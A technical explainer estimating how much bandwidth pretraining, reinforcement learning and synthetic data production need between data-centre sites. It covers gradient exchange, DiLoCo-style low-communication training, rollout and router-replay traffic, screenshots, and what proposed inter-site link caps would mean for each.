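# How much bandwidth reinforcement learning and synthetic data production need between training sites

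## What do pretraining, reinforcement learning and synthetic data production send between machines?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train the most capable ones, known as frontier models, on thousands of specialised chips called accelerators (mostly graphics processing units, or GPUs), which exchange data as they work. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a very large body of text, and copies of it on different groups of chips merge their results after every step. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the better ones more likely. In synthetic data production, a finished model writes text that a developer later uses for training.

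Developers often use all three to build a single model. *Kimi K2* (2025), by the Kimi Team at the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes pretraining on 15.5 trillion tokens (units of text, explained below), then using a large pipeline to synthesise examples of tool use, then RL in both real and synthetic environments.

Conventional pretraining sends an array of numbers about as large as the model between machines at every step. Reinforcement learning (RL) and synthetic data production send mostly text, though RL also needs to send out a new version of the model from time to time. This difference matters much more when the chips are on different campuses than when they are in one building.

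### Tokens, parameters and bytes

A model reads and writes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, gives a vocabulary size of 128K. Seventeen bits can identify any entry (2^17 = 131,072), so a token sent on its own takes up little more than two bytes.

A parameter, or weight, is one of the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. Each parameter takes two bytes in BF16, a common 16-bit format, and one byte in 8-bit formats such as FP8. *MOLT* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which describes an RL framework from NVIDIA, puts a trillion-parameter model at about 2 terabytes (TB, trillions of bytes) in 16-bit precision. The same model needs about 1 TB in an 8-bit format. A checkpoint is a full copy of the weights at one moment.

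Most of the largest open models are mixture-of-experts models. These contain many interchangeable blocks, called experts, and a small router that picks a few of them for each token. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only 104 billion of them on any one token, with 16 of 896 experts active. The compute needed to produce a token depends mainly on the active parameters, while the size of a checkpoint depends on all of them. A mixture-of-experts model therefore needs little compute for its size, but its weights take a long time to send over a slow connection.

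Developers partly offset this with smaller number formats. DeepSeek's download page for its V4 models lists the pretrained versions as mostly 8-bit, and the finished versions as 4-bit for expert weights and 8-bit for most of the rest.

### Links inside a site and between sites

Network speeds are usually measured in bits per second and file sizes in bytes. A byte is eight bits, so a link that runs at 400 gigabits per second carries 50 gigabytes (GB) per second. Here, a site is one data centre campus whose chips share a fast internal network, and an inter-site link is the long-distance connection between two sites.

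Connections within a site are very fast. In the test cluster of *Breaking Routing And Inter-device Dependencies in Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), each GPU has 900 GB/s of bandwidth, in both directions combined, to the other GPUs in its machine, and each network adapter between machines carries 50 GB/s each way. Long-distance connections vary far more in speed. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* gives 60 megabits per second as a typical consumer upload speed. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* uses 10 gigabits per second for an enterprise internet connection and cites 200 terabits per second as the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable.

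The last column below is arithmetic: 2 TB is 16 trillion bits, divided by the speed of the link in one direction.

| Link | Speed one way | Time to send a 2 TB checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer internet upload | 60 Mbit/s | about 3 days |
| Enterprise internet connection | 10 Gbit/s | about 27 minutes |
| One network adapter between machines | 400 Gbit/s | 40 seconds |
| One GPU's links to others in its machine | 3.6 Tbit/s | about 4 seconds |
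| The MAREA cable, all of it | 200 Tbit/s | under a tenth of a second |

A developer can get very high bandwidth between distant sites by laying enough fibre, but distance unavoidably adds delay. Epoch AI puts this delay at 5 microseconds per kilometre, or 24 milliseconds over a 4,800 km network. That delay hardly matters for an exchange every few seconds, but it would severely slow chips that have to exchange data many times within a single step.

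### Pretraining: averaging at every step

The usual way to spread pretraining over several groups of chips is data parallelism. Each group holds a full copy of the model and reads a different part of the current batch of text. Each copy computes a gradient from its errors in predicting that text. The gradient is a list of corrections, one for each parameter. The copies exchange their gradients and all apply the average, so they stay identical. These gradients are dense, meaning that nearly every entry carries information, so the copies cannot simply leave most of the entries out.

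DeepSeek trained the larger of its two V4 models on 33 trillion tokens, with at most 94.4 million tokens per step. Training therefore took at least about 350,000 steps, each with its own round of averaging.

A trillion-parameter model does not fit on one chip, so the chips within each copy also divide up individual layers, experts and long texts. In its guidance on training across data centres, NVIDIA says these finer divisions need frequent, high-bandwidth synchronisation that does not suit the delays between sites. Between sites, it favours data parallelism together with pipeline parallelism, in which different sites hold different layers. So when people talk about pretraining across sites, they mostly mean exchanging dense gradients between whole copies of the model.

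Developers can also use low-communication training, in which groups of chips train separately for many steps and merge their changes only occasionally. The best-known family of methods is DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication). Douillard (2026), writing for the DiLoCo team at Google DeepMind, describes a version that divides a run into separate "islands" of compute, with data flowing asynchronously between them. The constant, heavy gradient traffic associated with pretraining therefore comes from the standard method, which a developer with a poor link has an incentive to abandon.

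### The reinforcement learning loop

RL works as a loop. A developer draws a batch of tasks, say mathematics problems or bugs in a code repository. The rollout fleet, the chips that run the current model, makes several attempts at each task. Each attempt produces a rollout, a record of the text the model wrote along with any tool calls and their results. Reward scoring then gives each rollout a number. The learner, a second group of chips, takes a batch of scored rollouts and changes the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. It then sends a weight update to the fleet, which uses the new version of the model for the next rollouts.

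The computation needed for scoring depends on the task. DeepSeek uses simple rules or test cases for tasks with checkable answers. For the rest, the model being trained grades the rollouts against a rubric, which uses accelerator time. Where scoring happens also affects traffic. In *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025), an experiment in RL across machines contributed over the internet, the machines that generated the rollouts also ran the tests on them, so the text did not have to be sent to a separate scorer.

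Writing the rollouts takes most of the time in the loop. Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing* (2026), a survey of 16 open-source RL libraries, estimates that one NVIDIA H100 GPU would need about 3.7 hours to write a batch of 512 rollouts of 32,000 tokens each with a 32-billion-parameter model. If the learner and the fleet share chips, each has to wait for the other. The survey found that library developers had converged on giving them separate chips, with a buffer of finished rollouts in between, so that both can run continuously.

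That separation creates the network traffic, in three flows:

- Rollouts go from the fleet to the scorer and the learner. They consist of text plus some bookkeeping, such as the probability that the model assigned to each token when it wrote it.
- Weight updates go from the learner to the fleet. An update can be a whole checkpoint, or a delta, which contains only the values that changed since the previous one.
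- Gradients circulate inside the learner, whose chips have to average them much as they do in pretraining.

Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) judge in *SparseRL-Sync* that the rollout flow is typically less demanding than the weight flow, which grows with model size. For a 32-billion-parameter model, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) report in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* that the weights take up 62 GB in BF16 and the gradients 128 GB, because the learner computes gradients in a 32-bit format. The gradient flow is therefore the heaviest per exchange, but it doesn't cross the link between sites as long as the whole learner is at one site.

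Because the learner and the fleet run on separate chips, the fleet keeps writing rollouts with an old version of the model while the learner computes a new one. The fleet's lag, measured in learner steps, is called staleness. If the learner has reached step 100, a rollout written with the weights from step 97 has a staleness of 3. The learner can correct for a modest lag by reweighting each token according to how its probability has changed since the fleet wrote it. Slower links lengthen the lag, so a shortage of bandwidth in RL first makes the data staler and only later leaves chips idle.

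Mixture-of-experts models add another item to the rollout data. Small numerical differences between the fleet's software and the learner's can make the router pick different experts for the same token, and the learner would then update experts that the fleet didn't use. With router replay, the fleet records which experts the model used for every token at every layer, and the learner uses the same ones. This record is sent with the text and can be much larger.

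Developers can choose, to some extent, how far apart to put the learner and the rollout fleet. In the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), the two occupy separate pools of GPUs but share a fast interconnect, and the weights go directly from chip to chip. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, spread them over a much larger distance. According to its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the RL run for a model with 1.04 trillion parameters used GPUs in three regions, with rollout clusters in the United States and Europe. After every learner step, the learner uploaded a delta of a few gigabytes to ordinary cloud storage and each cluster downloaded it from there, so no cluster needed a direct connection to the learner. This is a production system at roughly the scale of interest here, which makes it better evidence than any small experiment that RL can run over long distances. It does not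 show how the same arrangement would perform under a deliberately tight bandwidth limit, since Cursor had no reason to reduce its bandwidth use further than was convenient.

### Synthetic data production

Synthetic data production has the simplest networking needs of the three. The model's weights stay fixed, so a developer copies the checkpoint once to each site that will run it, then sends prompts and collects the text. The copies don't need to exchange data. Epoch AI describes both RL rollouts and synthetic data generation as easier to spread across sites than pretraining.

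Some synthetic data production works much like RL, however. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes text, a teacher model scores each token, and a learner updates the student. Hugging Face points out that this has the same structure as RL, with the teacher in place of the scorer, so it also needs regular weight updates. DeepSeek trained specialist versions of its V4 models with RL, then combined them into one with on-policy distillation. Producing synthetic data can need a single transfer of weights or hundreds, depending on the method.

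### The reference run

Published systems differ in size, hardware and purpose, so comparing their traffic directly is difficult. A single worked example, the reference run, puts the flows on one scale. Its numbers are illustrative, and no developer has published a run with exactly these settings:

- The model has 1 trillion parameters. A checkpoint is 2 TB in BF16, or about 1 TB in an 8-bit format.
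- When the two sites, A and B, pretrain the model together, they complete one step every 10 seconds.
- For RL, the learner sits at site A and the rollout fleet at site B. The fleet has 10,000 accelerators, each of which produces 500 tokens a second.
- The learner completes one step every 10 minutes. In that time the fleet writes 10,000 × 500 × 600 = 3 billion tokens.

The model size is realistic, but some models are now larger. Kimi K2 has 1 trillion parameters and Composer 2 has 1.04 trillion, while the larger DeepSeek-V4 model has 1.6 trillion and Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. Multiplying the checkpoint size by 2.8 gives the size for Kimi K3.

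Ten seconds per pretraining step is also reasonable. Epoch AI estimated about 4.8 seconds per step for a hypothetical 100-day run on a cluster far larger than any today. The minimum for DeepSeek's bigger model, 350,000 steps, would take about 40 days at 10 seconds per step.

Hugging Face cites about 1,200 tokens a second from one H100 running a 32-billion-parameter model. Kimi K2 activates 32 billion parameters per token, so the arithmetic per token should be roughly similar, but a 2 TB checkpoint would fill the memory of 25 H100s, which lose time exchanging data with one another. The figure of 500 tokens a second per chip allows for that. Newer chips would probably be faster, and rollout traffic would rise in proportion.

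The weakest assumption is the 10-minute RL step, because shorter steps would increase the weight traffic, the heaviest flow between sites. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, lists RL batches of 1,024 to 2,048 rollouts with room for 64,000 to 128,000 tokens each. Even if every rollout filled its space, the largest batch would be about 260 million tokens, less than a tenth of the reference run's 3 billion, and the reference fleet would generate it in under a minute. A developer could therefore use the same chips to take many more, smaller steps. The rollout traffic per second would stay the same, but the fleet would need new weights every minute instead of every ten, so the weight traffic would go up tenfold.

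With these settings, the pretraining run makes 60 gradient exchanges in the time that the RL run makes one weight update.

### Why limits on links bring the question up

Some researchers have proposed restraining AI training with a link cap, a rule or agreement that limits how much data may cross a link between sites per second or per hour. The proposal is attractive because large training runs seem to need either one very large site, which is hard to hide, or conspicuous connections between smaller ones. According to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, anyone who split training across facilities small enough to escape notice would still have to connect them with huge amounts of fibre, and the construction would be easy to track.

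That reasoning fits work in which sites exchange dense gradients every few seconds, but it fits Cursor's run badly because the learner and the rollout clusters communicated through commercial cloud storage and needed no new cable. A cap tight enough to stop conventional pretraining across two sites might barely affect a rollout fleet at the other end of the same link. Epoch AI expects that much of the compute in a future 10-gigawatt cluster would go to RL rollouts and synthetic data. If so, the value of a link cap depends on how many bytes these phases need to send between sites and how much of frontier training they come to make up.

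## How much bandwidth would pretraining need between sites?

Suppose sites A and B pretrain the reference run's model together by data parallelism. A 16-bit gradient is the same size as the checkpoint, 2 TB, and the sites swap gradients once every 10 seconds, so in each direction the link carries:

2 TB × 8 bits per byte ÷ 10 seconds = 1.6 terabits per second (Tbit/s)

That comes to 720 TB an hour. A mixture-of-experts design doesn't reduce the traffic, because a batch of tens of millions of tokens uses practically every expert, so the gradient still covers all the parameters. Sending gradients in a 32-bit format would double the traffic.

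### Why the exchange holds up the next step

The averaged gradient determines the weights that both sites use in the next step, so neither site can start that step until the exchange has finished. If the chips sat idle during the transfer, a 1.6 Tbit/s link would add 10 seconds of waiting to every 10 seconds of computing, doubling the training time. Keeping the delay to 5% of the computing time would require sending 2 TB in half a second, or 32 Tbit/s.

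Developers can avoid much of this delay by overlapping the transfer with the computation. In each step, the model makes its predictions in a forward pass, then a backward pass computes the gradient from the last layer to the first. Epoch AI points out that the sites can start exchanging the last layer's gradient before the backward pass has finished. The backward pass takes about two thirds of the computation. If the link is busy throughout it and idle during the forward pass, the reference run needs 16 terabits ÷ 6.7 seconds, or 2.4 Tbit/s. The 1.6 Tbit/s figure is the minimum for this method, and the real requirement depends on how much of the transfer overlaps with the computation.

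Distance matters much less than the volume of data, since a delay of milliseconds is negligible in a 10-second step. NVIDIA tested this with a 340-billion-parameter model, splitting 3,072 GPUs evenly between data centres in Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 km apart. The round trip took 21 milliseconds. By cutting the gradient into chunks and sending them while the GPUs were computing, NVIDIA kept over 96% of the throughput it got from a single data centre. NVIDIA doesn't give the bandwidth of the link, so the test is good evidence that delay is manageable, but it doesn't show how little bandwidth would be enough.

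### A ten-gigawatt run across 23 sites

Epoch AI worked out what ordinary data parallelism would need at a far larger scale. Its scenario has 23 data centres in the eastern United States, connected by a 4,800 km fibre network. Each sits beside an existing gas power plant with 300 to 800 megawatts to spare. Together the data centres would draw 10 gigawatts and run about 3.7 million GPUs.

The hypothetical model has 72 trillion parameters, of which 4 trillion are active on any token, and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens in 100 days. Epoch AI estimated that batches larger than about 1.1 billion tokens would bring little benefit. At that batch size, training takes 1.8 million steps of about 4.8 seconds each. Epoch AI allowed 250 milliseconds per step for the exchange, so training would take at most 5% longer even if the exchange did not overlap with computation.

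A 72-trillion-parameter gradient in a 16-bit format is about 1.15 million gigabits. To send it in time, each pair of neighbouring sites would need a connection of 6,000 Tbit/s in both directions, thirty times the capacity of the MAREA cable. The transfer would take about 190 milliseconds, and the distance would add 24 milliseconds. Most of this bandwidth requirement comes from the no-overlap assumption. If the transfer were spread evenly over the whole step, each connection would need about 240 Tbit/s.

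Even so, the network would cost far less than the data centres and servers. Epoch AI put it at $410 million, with $290 million for laying fibre and $120 million for switches. The data centres would cost about $90 billion to build and the server racks another $150 billion. The network estimate leaves out amplifiers along the route, which Epoch AI expected to add only a few million dollars.

By the same equipment figures, the reference run would need little fibre. Epoch AI assumes 800 gigabits per second (Gbit/s) for each channel of light and 64 channels on a pair of fibres, or 51.2 Tbit/s per pair. The reference run's 1.6 Tbit/s would fill two of the 64 channels, and even the 32 Tbit/s version would fit on one pair. Digging a trench costs about $53,000 per kilometre, compared with $6,700 for the 120 pairs of fibre that would go into it. Building a new route might therefore be easy to notice,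 but a developer with access to a few spare fibres on an existing route would have little to build. Cost would not stop a well-funded company from connecting two sites, so a link cap would have to rely on enforcement.

Epoch AI expected companies to spread out from a single large campus only when they couldn't get enough power in one place, because long networks add points of failure, permits and engineering work. *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, 2026) reports that the largest clusters are now outgrowing single data centres and that Google, Cisco and Marvell are pursuing networks that span regions.

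### Low-communication training

In DiLoCo, both sites start with the same weights. Each then trains on its own data for a number of steps, written H, and the two copies drift apart. After H steps, each site subtracts its current weights from the shared starting weights. The result is an array the size of the model that records the net effect of all H steps. The sites exchange these arrays and average them. With M sites, starting weights θ and site m's final weights θₘ, the average is:

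Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ − θₘ)

The sites then treat Δ as a gradient and take one "outer" step from θ, usually with momentum, which carries over part of the direction of earlier outer steps. Both sites load the resulting weights and begin another H steps.

Each merge moves as much data as an ordinary gradient exchange, 2 TB each way in the reference run, so the saving comes from merging less often. With a merge every 100 steps, the sites send 2 TB every 1,000 seconds, an average of 16 Gbit/s.

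In the original version of DiLoCo, a link that only matched the 16 Gbit/s average would leave the chips idle half the time, because they wait while the whole array crosses the link. At that speed the transfer takes 1,000 seconds, as long as the computing between merges. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, simulated a 671-billion-parameter model with 20-second steps. With a merge every 100 steps, it needed 4.3 Gbit/s to keep the chips busy half the time, but 268 Gbit/s to reach the strictest target they simulated.

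Later versions spread the transfer out. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Google's Decoupled DiLoCo Team, 2026) divides the model into 24 fragments and sends one at every step, so each fragment merges once every 24 steps. Each transfer overlaps with two steps of training, and the chips don't wait for it. The link carries a steady flow, so its bandwidth only needs to be slightly above the average transfer rate.

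The sites can also compress what they send. In a 2-billion-parameter model, *Decoupled DiLoCo* cut each value from 16 bits to 4, and the loss, a measure of the model's errors in predicting text, rose by only 0.09%. At 2 bits it rose by 32%. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) compressed further by sending only the 64 largest of every 4,096 values, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. Each participant saved what it left out and added it to the next merge. The scheme reduced each transfer more than 146-fold compared with sending every value at 32 bits.

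Applying these settings to the reference run gives the calculated figures below. No one has trained a model of this size with any of the last three methods.

| Method | Sent each way per exchange | Time between exchanges | Average rate each way | Volume each way per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism, 16-bit | 2 TB | 10 s | 1.6 Tbit/s | 720 TB |
| Merge every 100 steps, 16-bit | 2 TB | 1,000 s | 16 Gbit/s | 7.2 TB |
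| Merge every 100 steps, 4-bit | 0.5 TB | 1,000 s | 4 Gbit/s | 1.8 TB |
| Merge every 30 steps, Covenant-72B compression | 27 GB | 300 s | 0.7 Gbit/s | 0.3 TB |

A 10 Gbit/s enterprise connection would be too slow for the second row, since sending 2 TB takes about 27 minutes and the next merge comes after 17 minutes. It would be easily fast enough for the third row.

Google's Decoupled DiLoCo team trained a 12-billion-parameter model on eight groups of chips spread across four regions of the United States, at about the same speed as with all the chips in one data centre. According to Douillard, the links between regions provided 2 to 5 Gbit/s. Data parallelism over the same links was more than ten times slower. That comparison is the relevant one for a developer under a link cap, though the team calls it somewhat contrived because a company planning a large run would arrange for more bandwidth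 in advance.

### What it costs in model quality

*Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) explains that the copies of the model diverge further as H grows, so their average becomes a worse substitute for the update that tightly synchronised training would have made.

The penalty is clear in small models and shrinks as models grow. Charles and colleagues merged every 30 steps and compared the final loss with that of data parallelism. With eight copies, the loss was 3.9% higher at 35 million parameters and 1.1% higher at 2.4 billion. With two copies, the number relevant to the reference run, the loss was 0.19% lower than with data parallelism at 10 billion parameters. They also found that increasing the number of steps between merges raised the loss less in larger models.

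Small differences in loss can represent a lot of compute. Epoch AI calculated from these results that going from one copy to eight is equivalent to losing a third of the training compute. A developer could make up for that by training longer, so a link cap might mainly make training more expensive.

Comparisons on benchmarks, which test what a model can do, are less clear. The Decoupled DiLoCo team found that a 9-billion-parameter model trained as eight copies averaged 68.0 on text tests, against 67.8 for data parallelism, and 55.3 against 56.2 on vision tests. When the team gave 5-billion-parameter models the same further training, the DiLoCo model scored much better on school mathematics (35.4 against 23.8) and worse on a test of knowledge (18.6 against 21.4). Such large differences in both directions suggest that the tests are noisy. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) notes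 that most studies had compared only loss, leaving performance on later tasks underexplored. The Google team reports that the variant of DiLoCo used in that paper was worse than data parallelism even during pretraining.

The largest of these runs with published benchmark comparisons is Covenant-72B. Lidin and colleagues trained its 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens, with up to 20 participants who each had at least eight GPUs and communicated over the internet. Communication took 70 seconds for every 20 minutes of computing. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the model scored 67.1, against 65.6 for LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in a conventional cluster on nearly twice as many tokens. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, it scored 80.6 against 84.3. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that these comparisons are not fully controlled, because the data and training recipes differed.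 LLaMA-2 also dates from 2023, so matching it is weak evidence of how the method would perform at today's frontier.

The reported link speeds are also uncertain. Lidin and colleagues report 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads. With their compression settings, each participant would download about 2 GB from each of 19 others, which would take ten minutes at 500 megabits per second. At 500 megabytes per second it would take about 75 seconds, close to the time they report. The download speed was therefore probably nearer 4 Gbit/s, which is still far below what data parallelism would need.

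None of this work comes close to the reference run in scale. *DiLoCoX* (2025) describes a similar framework for models above 100 billion parameters, which it reports was the largest for decentralised clusters at the time. Covenant-72B took roughly 5 × 10²³ operations, using the common rule of six per parameter per token. Epoch AI put the largest internet training runs of late 2025 in the same range, about a thousandth of the compute used for the biggest models then. The trend with size is encouraging for developers who want to use DiLoCo, and two sites is the easiest case, but no one has publicly tested whether the quality holds at a trillion parameters.

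Because of low-communication training, RL's bandwidth needs should be compared with two baselines. For a developer whose links have no limit, the fair comparison is data parallelism, at 1.6 Tbit/s. Under a bandwidth cap, the alternative to RL would be pretraining with occasional merges, at 16 Gbit/s or less. An RL run that sent 10 Gbit/s between sites would use less than 1% as much bandwidth as data parallelism, but more than 60% as much as pretraining with occasional merges.

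## How much data do rollouts and reward scoring send?

In the reference run, the fleet at site B generates 5 million tokens a second, and the learner at site A trains on all of them. The bandwidth needed depends on how much data the fleet sends with each token, which is about eight bytes for plain text. Sending screenshots or the extra records for mixture-of-experts models can multiply the traffic by a hundred or more.

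### Eight bytes per token

A token's ID needs only 17 bits, but RL software commonly stores it as a 32-bit integer, which takes 4 bytes. The probability that the learner needs to correct for staleness takes another 4 bytes. The fleet sends it as a logarithm, called the log-probability. The reference run's rollouts therefore need:

10,000 accelerators × 500 tokens per second × 8 bytes = 40 MB/s, or 0.32 Gbit/s

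The traffic comes to 144 GB an hour, or 24 GB per learner step. Data parallelism would need 5,000 times as much bandwidth, and pretraining with a merge every 100 steps would need 50 times as much. Packing the data more tightly would halve the traffic, because a 17-bit ID and a 16-bit log-probability take up about 4 bytes together.

The fleet has to send token IDs rather than text because the same text can split into tokens in more than one way. RadixArk's *Miles v0.1* (2026), a report on the company's RL software, explains that a learner that rebuilds the tokens from text can end up training on a sequence the model never generated, for example because a program along the way reformatted a tool call.

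The other standard parts of a rollout record are small. LMSYS's *Mooncake for Miles* (2026) lists rewards, sequence lengths, identifiers and loss masks, which mark the tokens the model generated. A mask needs one bit per token, and a reward takes a few bytes per rollout.

In agentic tasks, where the model uses tools over many turns, rollouts also include the tools' output. Prime Intellect's *RL at 1T Scale*, which describes the company's open-source RL software, reports that in some tasks the model reads as many as four tokens for each one it writes. If all the tokens it reads were new text, the reference run would send another 20 million tokens a second. These tokens take 4 bytes each, because the learner doesn't need log-probabilities for text the model didn't write, so the total would be 120 MB/s, or about 1 Gbit/s. The real figure would be lower, since chips that spend more time reading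 write fewer tokens.

In a real run, RadixArk trained GLM-5.2, a model with 744 billion parameters, on command-line coding tasks, with 32 GPUs generating rollouts and 32 training. Each step used 64 rollouts of at most 65,536 tokens and took a median of 263 seconds. At 8 bytes per token, that is at most 34 MB per step, or about 1 megabit per second, which a home internet connection could carry. Even if every rollout had reached its maximum length, the learner would have received only about 500 tokens a second per rollout GPU, including tool output. The reference run's 500 tokens a second is therefore probably high for agentic work.

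### Router replay

For a mixture-of-experts model, router replay adds a record of the experts that the fleet used, so that the learner can use the same ones. Without this record, the learner can select different experts, because the router at each layer keeps only the highest-scoring experts and a small numerical difference can change the order of two with nearly equal scores. *Miles v0.1* gives the example of a fleet that sends a token to experts 2 and 7 while the learner, with the same weights, picks 2 and 8. Over many layers, tokens and steps, such mismatches can destabilise training.

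*Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) introduced router replay, in which the learner reuses the fleet's expert choices, and Cursor used it for Composer 2. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, the learner's router still computed its scores, so training could still adjust it. Cursor also had the learner substitute one of its own candidates when its router gave a recorded expert an implausibly low score. Prime Intellect reports that router replay cuts the mismatch between fleet and learner by an order of magnitude.

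The size of the record follows from the model's design:

bytes per token = mixture-of-experts layers × experts used per layer × bytes per choice

Suppose the reference model has 60 such layers with 256 experts each and uses 8 experts per layer for each token, so each token comes with 480 choices. These numbers are realistic. A.X K2, a 688-billion-parameter model from a South Korean government project, has 60 mixture-of-experts layers and 256 experts, according to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026). The *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) gives 8 active experts per token for its predecessor.

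One byte is enough to identify any of 256 experts, but software often uses more. *Routed Experts Replay*, a documentation page for the widely used language model program vLLM, specifies two bytes per choice. *Miles v0.1* uses four, and gives a size of about 60 MB for the record of a 32,000-token rollout on a model of this shape. The token IDs and log-probabilities for the same rollout take about 0.25 MB.

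The table shows what this means for the reference run.

| What the fleet sends | Bytes per token | Traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Tightly packed IDs and log-probabilities | about 4 | 0.16 Gbit/s |
| IDs and log-probabilities at 4 bytes each | 8 | 0.32 Gbit/s |
| The same, plus routing at 1 byte per choice | 488 | 20 Gbit/s |
| The same, plus routing at 2 bytes per choice | 968 | 39 Gbit/s |
| The same, plus routing at 4 bytes per choice | 1,928 | 77 Gbit/s |

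At two bytes per choice, the routing records for one learner step total 2.9 TB, more than the model's 2 TB checkpoint. Rollouts usually need less bandwidth than weights, but with router replay they can need more, even if a full checkpoint is sent after every 10-minute step, which would average 27 Gbit/s. The routing records would also need more than twice the 16 Gbit/s that the reference model would need for pretraining with a merge every 100 steps.

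Published figures are in the same range. Prime Intellect says that routing data in large deployments can reach tens of gigabits per second and grow to hundreds of gigabytes. It doesn't give the size of the fleet, and it attributes the difficulty to the load on the processors that handle the data, not to a lack of network capacity. *EPIC* (2026), a paper on a more stable RL method, calculates the storage needed for routing choices in a 30-billion-parameter model with 48 mixture-of-experts layers and 8 active experts. A batch of 512 responses would need 3.4 GiB (a GiB is about 1.07 GB) at one byte per choice and 13.5 GiB at four. Those figures assume that the software pads every response to the maximum length of 18,432 tokens. Sending only the real tokens is an easy way to reduce the data, by about half if responses are 9,000 tokens long.

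Tool output increases the routing traffic. The learner has to process the whole rollout, including the parts the model only read, so vLLM returns routing choices for the prompt as well. If the model read four new tokens for each one it wrote, the routing traffic at two bytes per choice could approach 200 Gbit/s. This is also an upper limit, because the fleet would write more slowly.

Bigger models produce bigger routing records, but not necessarily more traffic. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) gives 93 layers for Kimi K3, which uses 16 experts per token. Even if every layer is a mixture of experts, storing each choice in two bytes takes about 3 KB per token, three times the figure for the reference model. But Kimi K3 also activates more than three times as many parameters per token as Kimi K2, so the same chips would write less than a third as many tokens. The traffic would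 be about 37 Gbit/s. The model in the *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) uses only one expert per layer, so its record is an eighth of the size it would be with eight experts. Its developers pack the routing choices in with the token IDs.

### How far developers can cut the routing data

Better packing alone would provide some of the saving. The learner needs the set of 8 experts, out of 256, that the fleet used at each layer, but not their order, because its own router recomputes the weight each one gets. There are about 4 × 10¹⁴ possible sets, so 49 bits are enough to identify one, compared with 64 bits at one byte per expert. That would cut the routing traffic to about 15 Gbit/s.

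General-purpose compression should shrink these records even more, because routers favour some experts over others and similar tokens tend to take similar routes. *Does the Same Token Mean the Same State?* (2026), a study of routing patterns, stores its records as compressed 16-bit numbers. Few published measurements show how far such records shrink, so a large reduction is not a safe assumption. A fleet could also send only the choices where competing experts had nearly equal scores, since those are the most likely to differ at the learner, but that idea is untested here.

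Another option is to record the choices in the learner. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) describes this version, known as R2. The learner runs each rollout through the model once, records which experts it used, and repeats those choices while it updates the weights, so no routing data crosses the link. But R2 deals only with routing changes caused by the updates, not with differences between the fleet's software and the learner's. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* points out that R2 has no effect if the learner makes only one update per batch.

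Developers can also train without replay. RadixArk turned it off for the GLM-5.2 run, reasoning that replay may help little when the fleet and the learner run asynchronously, because so many other things also cause mismatch. Instead, the learner reweighted each token and capped the size of the correction. Over 100 steps, the mismatch stayed about level and the average reward rose from 0.438 to 0.556, though RadixArk cautions that the rise in a single run could be due to chance. *EPIC* also trains without replay, by limiting how far the probability of all the text up to each token can drift. It beat five other methods on mathematics problems, with a 30-billion-parameter model and 300 training steps.

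A third approach is to prevent the mismatch. *Miles v0.1* describes a slower mode in which the fleet and the learner compute exactly the same log-probabilities. So far it works only for two small models that aren't mixtures of experts. Prime Intellect runs both sides in the same 8-bit format, which reduces the mismatch without removing it.

This suggests that developers accept the extra data from router replay because they have bandwidth to spare. A developer under a link cap would probably pack the records tightly or drop them. That could make training less stable, and there is too little public evidence on very large models to show how serious the problem would be. Cursor's run at least shows that replay can work with rollout clusters on two continents.

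### Screenshots and screen recordings

Computer-use tasks, in which a model operates a graphical interface, are a more obvious exception to the assumption that rollouts contain only text. The model sees a screenshot before each action, and the learner needs the same image to train on that action. Anyscale, the company behind the distributed computing framework Ray, says in *Ray Direct Transport RDMA Support in Ray Core* that rollout transfers are fairly small for text-only models but can become a performance problem for models that also handle images or other media.

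Measured sizes for screenshot traffic in RL are hard to find, so the following is arithmetic on assumed values. Suppose the model writes 500 tokens between screenshots. The reference fleet would then process 10,000 screenshots a second. A 1920 × 1080 screen has about 2 million pixels with three colour values each, and the traffic depends on how the fleet stores them:

| Form of each screenshot | Size | Traffic in the reference run |
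|---|---|---|
| Compressed image file (assumed size) | 0.5 MB | 40 Gbit/s |
| Uncompressed, 1 byte per colour value | 6.2 MB | 500 Gbit/s |
| Prepared for the model, 4 bytes per colour value | 25 MB | 2 Tbit/s |

The bandwidth in the last row exceeds the 1.6 Tbit/s that data parallelism needs, but the fleet can easily avoid this by sending the compressed file and letting the learner unpack it. *Scaling Large Vision-Language Model RL Training via Efficient Load Balancing* describes a similar system, which keeps only lightweight information about each image at the central controller and leaves the decoding to the machines that use it. Real totals should be lower than those in the table, because reading images takes up chip time and many models use images smaller than a full screen. Many agentic tasks, such as RadixArk's command-line problems, involve no images.

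Images, video, audio and router-replay records can slow training down even inside a data centre. Verl's developers found that the open-source RL library's central controller became a bottleneck when it had to pass this data along. verl's *TransferQueue Data System* reports that a new way of moving the data improved end-to-end performance by 49.1% in training with mixed media on 128 H100 GPUs. A faster link would not have fixed most of the inefficiency, because it came from how the software handled the data.

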